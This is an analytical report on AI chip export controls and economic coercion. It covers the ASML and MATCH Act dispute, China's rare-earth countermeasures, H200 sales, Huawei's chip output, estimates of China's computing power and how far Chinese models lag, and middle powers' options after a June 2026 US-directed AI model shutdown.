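In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) trace the power to exclude to the structure of global networks, which tend to grow around a few hubs because new users connect where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use it, can cut off an adversary (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Their examples are financial messaging and the internet. The November rule on remote access to chips has both effects to a small degree, since it can stop supplies to a data centre and requires the operator to find out who its customers are.

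This explains why Washington can make threats better than it explains when partners give in. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model that decision in three stages. First, every government sets policy for its own industries, for instance by subsidising a local supplier. Then a dominant country, the hegemon, tells foreign firms what they must do to keep buying from it. Finally, firms accept or refuse, and production takes place. A firm accepts only if:

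value with access − cost of the demands ≥ value without access

This is the consent condition when the threat is certain. The hegemon raises its demands until complying is worth no more to the firm than refusing, so it captures everything the firm gains from access. Governments anticipate this and build alternatives in the first stage, which raises the value of refusing. In the simplest version of the model, each government bars the hegemon's service completely. Countries then lose the efficiency of a shared system, and all of them are worse off than they would have been without the coercion or the defences against it.

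Clayton and colleagues call that complete break an extreme result, and their general model predicts only a move in that direction. They also find that a hegemon can gain by committing to limit its coercion, because other countries then have less reason to leave and the hegemon keeps more of its power.

The last few points of market share matter most in this model. A standard formula from trade economics, for the same general kind of production function, shows why. If a buyer loses suppliers that accounted for a share *s* of its spending, its costs rise by a factor of:

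(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

Here σ measures how easily the buyer can substitute one supplier's goods for another's. With an illustrative σ of 3, losing 60 per cent of supply multiplies costs by 1.6, losing 85 per cent by 2.6, and losing 95 per cent by 4.5. Going from 85 to 95 per cent therefore adds more to costs than losing the first 85 per cent. Even a small second supplier can be very valuable to a country that fears coercion.

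Applying the model to chips requires care because Clayton and colleagues built the simple version around payment systems, and they estimate that American power rests mainly on financial services. They also assume that each firm is so small that the hegemon can punish it without harming itself. That assumption does not hold for the most important company in the dispute over chipmaking equipment.

### How the Netherlands and Japan aligned

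A modern chip factory needs machines from several countries. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research are strong in depositing and etching layers of material. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with them, and Nikon and Canon, also Japanese, make lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography and is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. ASML's older immersion machines shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water. Chinese factories have used them to make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same wafer repeatedly.

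In 2019, after pressure from the first Trump administration, the Dutch government let a licence to export an EUV machine to China lapse, and it has not approved such a sale since. In October 2022 the United States stopped American toolmakers from supplying China's advanced factories, without first getting Japan and the Netherlands to do the same. ASML and Tokyo Electron could therefore make many sales that their American competitors could not.

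The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment in January 2023 but never published it. They could not act quickly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to the West's Cold War export control committee, because its members decide by consensus and Russia is one of them. Japan and the Netherlands used their national control lists instead. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines in September. Neither government named China in its rule.

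Both governments also followed Washington only in part. They controlled particular machines but did not copy the broader American limits on helping advanced Chinese factories. Chinese companies could still buy older immersion machines and have many of their existing ones serviced. They bought heavily while they could, and China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

American jurisdiction over foreign-made goods helped close part of the gap between American and allied controls. In October 2023, BIS claimed authority over certain older ASML machines bound for advanced chip factories if they contained any American parts. The Dutch government took back licensing of those machines in September 2024 under an exemption for countries with matching controls. That December, BIS similarly exempted Japan and the Netherlands from a new foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment.

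The Dutch case fits the consent condition well. The threat was credible because BIS had already written it into its regulations, and the reward was equally definite. But Dutch officials had their own worries about Chinese espionage and military technology, so they might have adopted some of these controls without any threat. Nobody outside the government knows how likely its ministers thought exclusion was, so the condition is easier to fit to a past decision than to use to predict one.

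### The MATCH Act dispute

Some members of Congress think the partners did too little. The MATCH Act reached the House on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a companion bill. The sponsors say they want to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment that they can't build themselves, and to close loopholes for servicing and for factories that no entity-based control covers (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026).

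The technology site Tom's Hardware describes how the bill would work:

1. Within 60 days, US agencies identify the equipment and factories to cover.
2. The Commerce Department then has 150 days to negotiate matching countrywide controls, mainly with the Netherlands and Japan.
3. If the talks fail, Commerce must extend the foreign direct product rule to any foreign-made tool that contains American software, technology or components.

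A company that defied the rule could lose access to American technology or face fines and asset seizures, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls*. The Senate version of the MATCH Act relies more on positive incentives for allies than the House version, which is more coercive. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that a later draft was narrower but still included a countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines.

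Relations worsened during the summer. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, which the company denied. Later in June, Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma went to Washington for talks on the bill and seemed mainly irritated by it, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

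By November the Dutch government had called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc (2026), *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China if the bill passed (Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Reuters, reported that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passed anyway, the Dutch would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU (Ma (2026), *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). Since 2023 the EU has had an Anti-Coercion Instrument, which lets it restrict trade, investment and public contracts in response to economic pressure.

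The Netherlands, a new member of Pax Silica, was opposing the bill. Tom's Hardware (2026) suggests that alliances like Pax Silica may only replace dependence on Beijing with closer oversight from Washington.

Whether ASML should comply depends heavily on how credible it finds the threat of a complete ban on American technology. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill would put up to $9 billion of the company's sales at risk. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales. If the $9 billion is roughly that share, total sales are about $45 billion. A complete ban could threaten most of that total, because ASML's EUV machines use light sources made in California. Assuming a ban would eliminate all $45 billion, and ignoring benefits and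 political consequences, ASML would do better to give up China if it thought the chance of a ban was above 20 per cent (9 ÷ 45).

A complete ban on ASML is hard to believe because Intel's factories and those that make Nvidia's chips need its machines. Washington could more credibly fine ASML or block American parts for machines going to China. Either penalty would cost ASML much less than a complete ban, but the company would have more reason to expect it.

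The bill would also raise the chance of punishment by taking the decision away from Commerce officials, who might prefer a quiet compromise. This makes the Dutch plan to ask Washington not to enforce the law more sensible, because it would lower that chance again.

The bill puts pressure on foreign governments first and companies second. In a paper on this choice of targets, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger point out that a foreign government can influence firms over which the hegemon has little direct power. For example, the Dutch government can refuse ASML an export licence for any machine, even one without American parts.

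ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing tools. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the argument is consistent with the substitution arithmetic, since a Chinese toolmaker can eventually fill the supply gap itself. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the bill might slip to 2027.

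### What American suppliers lost

Dutch and Japanese officials can look to the United States for evidence of how losing Chinese sales affects a supplier. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines American firms whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the study and revised it in February 2025.

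The economists matched the lists to a database of suppliers and customers. They compared affected suppliers with other American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. They tracked each firm from three years before the first listing to three years after. The two groups had followed similar trends before the listing, which makes it more likely that the controls caused the later differences between them.

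| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Share price, up to 20 days after the listing | Down 2.5% |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Investment | No significant change |

The fall in share prices cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion in total across the 156 suppliers in that part of the study. Banks also lent these firms less and charged them more.

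Affected suppliers did not replace the customers they lost, and had fewer customers in total over the next three years. Their number of American customers did not change significantly, and they did not shift towards Europe or Asian partners such as Japan and South Korea. They also pulled back from Chinese companies that were not on any list, ending 50 to 75 per cent more of those relationships than comparable firms and forming 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones in China. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that unlisted buyers would be listed later or would pass goods to listed ones.

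A partner weighing an American request may therefore lose more sales than it agrees to stop. The study also found signs of backfill. Revenue rose at non-American firms that already supplied the listed Chinese companies, and the effect was stronger for firms based in countries allied with the United States. Crosignani and colleagues cite ASML's sales to China before the Dutch controls as an example. The listed companies also found new Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly.

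The $130 billion is a one-time change in investors' valuation of these firms, not an annual cost. The study also doesn't estimate the value of any gain in security, and most of its evidence predates the AI chip boom. Nvidia's sales grew enormously after the 2022 controls because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply. A toolmaker in a weaker market would find it harder to replace Chinese customers.

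### After the June 2026 shutdown

Besides the dispute over what ASML can sell, partners worry about quickly losing technology they buy. In June 2026, a US directive to Anthropic led the company to switch off its two best models worldwide. President Emmanuel Macron of France responded by publicly warning that Europe's governments can't rely on AI that could disappear overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They report that some businesses had built the models into daily operations and had to stop in the middle of tasks. Buying through a large cloud company gave no protection, because the legal duty fell on the model's developer.

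Woodward and Rogoyski think Farrell and Newman's theory would predict the rush to find other suppliers after the shutdown. They accept that the shutdown might be a one-off, since Washington restored access within weeks and American developers earn a growing share of their income abroad. But they think a government that has used such a power is likely to use it again.

European governments were already trying to reduce their dependence. Aaronson traces the EU's policy of "open strategic autonomy" to the years after the 2008 financial crisis. The EU's InvestAI programme, which predates the shutdown, aims to mobilise €200 billion and would help pay for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. Together they would have at most 500,000 processors, fewer than the 550,000 or so that Woodward and Rogoyski estimate for a single American site, Colossus 2. The EU would still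 import the processors, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's.

The think tank CNAS had described the same problem in its Sovereign AI Index two months before the shutdown. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the index, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI and produced all 50 of the top-ranked models. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for more than two thirds of disclosed spending on national AI projects. About 70 per cent of the projects in the index have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. CNAS concludes that a country that builds its own data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly shifts its dependence to another layer of the technology, such as chips.

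### Which layers a middle power can own

Woodward and Rogoyski identify training frontier models as the one part of AI that a middle power can't realistically control. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion, excluding researchers' pay. Woodward and Rogoyski give their other cost estimates only as orders of magnitude.

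| Layer | What a country can own | Rough cost | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and law | Control over public data and the power to audit AI systems | Mainly legal and administrative | Foreign clouds that hold the data |
| Running models | Domestic servers for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Imported chips |
| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages | Under $10 million each | The original developer |
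| Testing and skills | Experts who can judge and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Access to the models they test |
| Frontier training | Very little | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Chips, power and scarce researchers |

Running an open-weight model is the best protection against another shutdown. The weights of Kimi K3 would fit on about 20 of Nvidia's H200s, but its developer recommends at least 64 processors to serve it properly. Sixty-four Blackwell chips would cost about $2.2 million, at roughly $35,000 each. A whole government would need many more, but a small country could afford enough for its hospitals' most important work.

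A country that loses access to an American model can switch to an open-weight one only if it already has the weights and the chips to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves and regularly practise switching to them. In July 2026, reports said that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open weights. If Washington pressed partners to adopt such restrictions, a hospital that used K3, a Chinese open-weight model, as its backup could lose both its American model and the replacement.

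An open model may also be weaker at the task that matters most. Woodward and Rogoyski care chiefly about cyber defence, where K3 still trailed the best closed models in July. They think older models are good enough for sorting alerts or reviewing code, and such models get cheaper quickly. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so it falls to an eighth in two years, but by then an attacker may have a better model.

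Britain shows how far a rich country can get with this approach. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and its AI Security Institute is one of the few government bodies able to test frontier models. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much. Britain also lost access to Anthropic's models in June. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining weakness is mostly diplomatic, and they want governments to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.

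ASML makes such a negotiation easier for the Netherlands. Although the country can't train a frontier model at American scale, American companies depend on ASML's machines for the best chips. For a middle power, owning one irreplaceable part of the supply chain may be worth more than having a modest version of every part. But few countries have such a company, and the MATCH Act is partly an attempt to take control of how the Dutch use theirs.

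### The comparison with GPS and Galileo

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis. Other powers now have systems of their own: Europe's Galileo, China's BeiDou and GLONASS, which Russia revived. Together they have cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that allies will pay for duplicate systems when they can't fully trust the provider's assurances.

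Galileo supports that conclusion well, because Europe built it despite decades of alliance with the United States. The other two systems are weaker evidence. The Soviet Union began GLONASS during the Cold War as a military rival to GPS, and China would probably have wanted its own system regardless of what the United States promised its allies.

The comparison with Galileo is less helpful on cost. A navigation satellite that works well today will still work well in ten years, but a frontier model can fall behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves put a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion, with chips that soon need replacing. Europe could finish Galileo, but it would have to keep paying to match the best American models. Galileo was also slow, offering its first services in 2016 although the EU and the European Space Agency were planning it by 1999.

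A phone can use GPS and Galileo together, so nobody had to give up the American system to benefit from the European one. Applications can switch between AI models almost as easily, but software written for Nvidia's chips is much harder to move to other chips. Washington can also cut off an AI customer more precisely than a GPS user, because it can have one company's account closed without affecting others. This makes a threat to cut off access easier to carry out, and so more credible.

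Galileo also shows that a shared alternative creates a new dependence. Britain helped pay for and build it, then lost its role in the secure government signal when it left the EU. The British government studied building its own system and dropped the plan in 2020.

In 2007 the United States eventually made a stronger promise, announcing that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal on purpose. This is close to the kind of commitment Clayton and colleagues recommend, because the United States gave up a means of coercion instead of just promising not to use it. But Europe had already launched the first test satellite for its own system, and it went on to build the rest.

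## China's countermeasures and the measured effect of controls

China has stronger reasons to replace American chips than Europe had to build Galileo, which it did because it could not be sure of GPS. Unlike Europe, China can also cut off materials that American factories need. The most important are the rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts, especially in powerful magnets. China mines most of them and does over 90 per cent of the refining, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Magnets are a tiny part of a car's cost, but Ford had to stop a Chicago assembly plant for a week in May 2025 when it ran short of them.

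### The exchange of autumn 2025

Beijing had already used this power twice. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. In April 2025, during the tariff dispute, it began requiring licences for seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in magnets for electric cars and missiles.

At the end of September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that indirect stakes count and that BIS adds separate owners' stakes together. If two listed firms owned 30 and 25 per cent of a Shenzhen factory, the rule would cover the factory even though neither firm controlled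 it.

China answered on 9 October with its broadest rare-earth controls so far, adding five elements, processing technology, and some battery and graphite materials. It also copied two American methods: a 50 per cent ownership test for companies on its control lists, and jurisdiction over foreign-made goods. A foreign company would have needed Chinese permission to ship certain products between two other countries if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value, a far lower threshold than Washington's usual 25 per cent. A $10,000 motor shipped from Germany to Mexico, for example, would have met the threshold with $10 of Chinese rare earths.

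Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. The two governments agreed to suspend their new measures for a year. Beijing got the better of this exchange, at least on export controls, because most of the measures it suspended had not taken effect, while the American rule had been in force for six weeks. BIS estimated that the suspension would save exporters only 245 licence applications in a year. That figure excludes sales that companies would have abandoned without applying, but China still appears to have threatened far more disruption than the rule caused.

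### What happened when the year ran out

BIS's suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end automatically on 10 November 2026. On 9 November BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, and China's commerce ministry did the same for the suspension of its October controls, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi had agreed to prolong the truce when Xi visited Washington in September.

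| Measure | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's licences for seven other rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| China's ban on selling dual-use goods to 16 US entities | April 2025 | Suspended for two months from 10 November |
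| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |

These suspensions only partly restore trade. Exporters to the 16 American entities must still apply for permission, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), so Beijing has replaced a ban with a licence requirement. The suspensions never applied to the April 2025 licences, which cover some of the most valuable magnet materials. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their pre-trade-war level when the two presidents met again in November.

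The Xi-Trump meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November settled very little. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", a framework they had announced in May. Xi also called for more communication on AI's security risks. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that Beijing's account did not mention the truce, rare earths or chip controls. Analysts expected any further extension of the truce to wait until the G20 summit in Miami in December. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told AsiaOne that Beijing had learned to keep its promises "step by step" so that it always has something left to withhold.

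This leverage probably restrained Washington for a while. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to an export control list since October. Shepardson and Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, call this the longest gap in more than a decade. But the November rule on remote access took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Beijing had promised to retaliate against such measures, yet five days later it extended its suspension of the gallium ban, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The threat seems to deter some American controls but not others. Carrying it out would also hurt Beijing, because foreign buyers would then pay for refineries elsewhere.

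### The H200s that Beijing kept out

After the United States opened the way to H200 sales, it approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a House committee count reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. But in July the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

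By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Officials had told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, to train models, but should favour Chinese chips for running them. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company had to keep most of its US allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland.

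Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) gives a much larger figure, citing two unnamed people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. At the same assumed price, those chips would be worth at least $15 billion, so the quarter's sales can't account for most of them. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded them as sales to China or the estimate is too high.

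On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips and had no current plans to resume. Kress gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before.

This episode complicates the American arguments both for and against selling to China. Commerce Secretary Lutnick hoped that Chinese developers would become dependent on American technology, but Beijing saw the same possibility and limited imports. Opponents of the sales feared that H200s would quickly add to China's computing power, but Chinese officials prevented most of that increase in 2026. Beijing's restrictions also make it harder to measure what American controls achieve, because they now cause some of China's shortage.

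Chinese companies still want American hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

### China's own chips

Beijing limits imports partly to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, and it is also spending heavily. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that the government aims to reach 9,800 exaflops of national AI computing capacity by 2030, backed by $532 billion of planned investment over five years. If the target counts dense 16-bit arithmetic, it would equal nearly 10 million of Nvidia's H100s. It would be easier to reach if it counts lower-precision arithmetic. Hart also reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia.

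Chip sales in China have already shifted from Nvidia towards Huawei. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while China legally imported about a million Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In the first half of 2026 Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China and Nvidia 678,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Huawei's shipments had risen 86 per cent in a year and Nvidia's had fallen 44 per cent.

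Part of this change came from the fall in Nvidia's sales. Based on the same percentages, Huawei shipped about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia a year earlier. If Huawei's output had stayed flat while Nvidia's sales fell, the ratio would have risen to 45 per cent. It rose to 84 per cent, so most of the gain came from Huawei's own growth.

Counting chips also overstates Chinese suppliers' contribution to computing power, because each of their chips does less work than Nvidia's best. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese chips have passed half of the domestic market, but developers still train their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia's.

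### How much computing power China has

Researchers usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. Their estimates of China's share of the world total still range from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent, mostly because the researchers count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% of the world total |
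| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world total |
| ChinaTalk, supply | Legal purchases, Chinese chips, smuggled chips and rented access | 2.8 million H100-equivalents |
| ChinaTalk, demand | Computing power that Chinese AI work appears to need | 2.8 million H100-equivalents |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives the lowest figure for China's share and finds that the share has fallen over time. Adding smuggled chips raises it to roughly 8 per cent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also adds the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its estimate is 2.8 million, with a wide 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It calls this an eighth of the world's computing power, though 2.8 million is closer to a seventh of the 20 million it cites.

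A second ChinaTalk writer reached almost the same total by estimating workloads, and the two didn't compare numbers until both had finished. Their agreement is only slightly reassuring, because the second writer describes the method as less precise and concedes that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

The estimate of smuggling is the least certain part. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations, then added an allowance for undetected smuggling. Its 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, or from less than half the median to more than double it. Trade records provide an independent indication of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Smuggling would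 explain the difference, but customs agencies often record different origins or values for the same shipment.

New production will matter more than the existing stock in a few years. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their performance:

- Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 6 million.
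- Its best chip of the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300.
- A quarter of the chips at a seventh of the performance gives Huawei about 4 per cent of Nvidia's output.

Somala and Bye's figures imply Huawei production of about 214,000 B300-equivalents this year. Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 from the Institute for Progress. By either estimate, Nvidia makes at least 25 times as many.

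Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of a single site, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the roofs and estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that the power available for computers. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were probably inside. They put the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

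### How far behind the models are

China trails America by much less in models than in chips. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, so China leads among models that anyone can download.

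The gap looks larger in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The two estimates cover different models and dates, so the change from October to December doesn't show that Chinese developers are catching up. A general index also mixes many skills, and developers know which tests go into it.

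A lag of three months, after four years of chip controls, looks like failure. Several things make that conclusion too quick.

Distillation lets a developer improve its model by training it on the outputs of the models it is trying to match. If Chinese companies depend on outputs from American models, they can stay close behind but can't overtake them, and the gap would widen if American providers cut off their access.

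Some Chinese models were only partly subject to the controls because they were trained overseas, such as those Alibaba and ByteDance trained in Southeast Asia. Because the quality of these models reflects access to American hardware, it is poor evidence of what Chinese engineers could do without it.

**Efficiency gains** help whoever comes second. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that trails by *t* months needs this fraction of the leader's computing power:

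2^(−t/8)

The fraction is 77 per cent after three months and 55 per cent after seven. This saving is modest and can't by itself explain how companies in a country with about an eighth of the world's computing power stay three months behind.

The better explanation is that training one good model takes only a small share of a country's chips. A training cluster of 100,000 H100s would use less than 4 per cent of China's estimated 2.8 million. Scarcity should first limit how many experiments researchers can run and how many customers a company can serve, which benchmark scores for the best model don't measure.

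**Unreleased American models** make the lead larger than it appears. Raschka compared publicly available models, but American developers release models some time after finishing them and have kept some for selected partners. If a company holds a model back for four months, a rival that appears three months behind is actually seven months behind. Chinese developers may hold models back too, though their delay would be shorter if they usually publish weights quickly.

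Researchers also cannot observe what would have happened without controls. China has plenty of engineers and electricity, so with unlimited Nvidia chips it might have caught up with the United States or taken the lead. A large gap would be equally hard to interpret, because American companies have more capital and Beijing has kept out hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington was willing to sell.

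### The case that controls work

The evidence is most persuasive on manufacturing, where researchers can trace how a control causes a shortage. Without ASML's most advanced machines, Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's partner, TSMC. Huawei can compensate with bigger chips, but these cost more and have more defects. It can also stack layers of circuits, but Somala and Bye don't expect its AI chips to use this until 2030, two years after Nvidia's. They conclude that Huawei will almost certainly not close the gap by 2030 and will probably stay around four years behind.

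Memory supply may restrict Huawei even more. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's output could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign high-bandwidth memory. Huawei could triple production in that time and still fall further behind, because Nvidia is growing too.

Chinese companies are paying smugglers' prices for Nvidia chips and moving training to Malaysia, which suggests that Huawei can't meet their needs. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost over 20 million yuan. Beijing's import limits must have pushed up the H200's price too, but they don't explain the Blackwell premium as easily, because Washington still bars those chips from China.

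This case is much stronger for controls on equipment and memory than for limits on chip sales. An H200 that reaches China adds to the country's computing power regardless of what SMIC can make, but it doesn't help SMIC print smaller circuits.

### The case that controls speed up substitution

Huawei made 200,000 chips in 2024 and is expected to make 1.5 million in 2026. American rules removed its strongest competitor just as demand for AI was rising, so Chinese cloud companies had to buy chips they would once have rejected. They had to report faults and rewrite their software, which makes switching easier for the next customer. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese suppliers to take 90% of that market.

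Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* argues that Chinese chips don't have to match Nvidia's on every measure. Each useful Chinese model gives the country's cloud companies more work and more reason to do it on local hardware. Running a finished model is easier to move to weaker chips than training one, so Huawei can build a large business from running models and use the income to improve.

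Beijing's refusal of the H200 is perhaps the best evidence for this view. Beijing would have less reason to turn away better chips during a shortage if it expected American supply to be reliable. Four years of changing rules have given Chinese officials an argument for self-reliance that Chinese technology companies find hard to answer, even though they mostly want Nvidia's chips.

It is unclear how much of this the controls caused. China set up a national fund for chipmakers in 2014, long before the first controls on AI chips, and Feith's examples of solar panels and batteries show that it can build an industry without American provocation. Controls may have brought the effort forward by several years or only by one. Growth from a small base can also look more important than it is. If each of the 1.5 million chips Huawei is to make in 2026 does half the work of an H100, as the Ascend 950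 does, that output equals about 750,000 H100s. The United States approved 879,000 chips for China in six months. If most of those were H200s and China had accepted them, they would have added roughly as much computing power as Huawei adds in a year.

Export controls can make Chinese companies switch to local chips sooner and still leave them with less computing power than they would otherwise have had. The loss is greatest in the early years and shrinks as local factories improve, so the timing of the switch matters more than whether it happens.

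### Data that would separate the two

If developers disclosed which chips they used for each model and where, researchers could compare Chinese models trained only on Chinese chips with those trained on Nvidia's. The first group's lag would be a far better measure of the effect of controls than the lag of the highest-scoring Chinese model.

| Evidence | If controls still bind | If substitution is catching up |
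|---|---|---|
| Models trained only on Chinese chips | They trail other Chinese models by a wide margin | They perform about as well |
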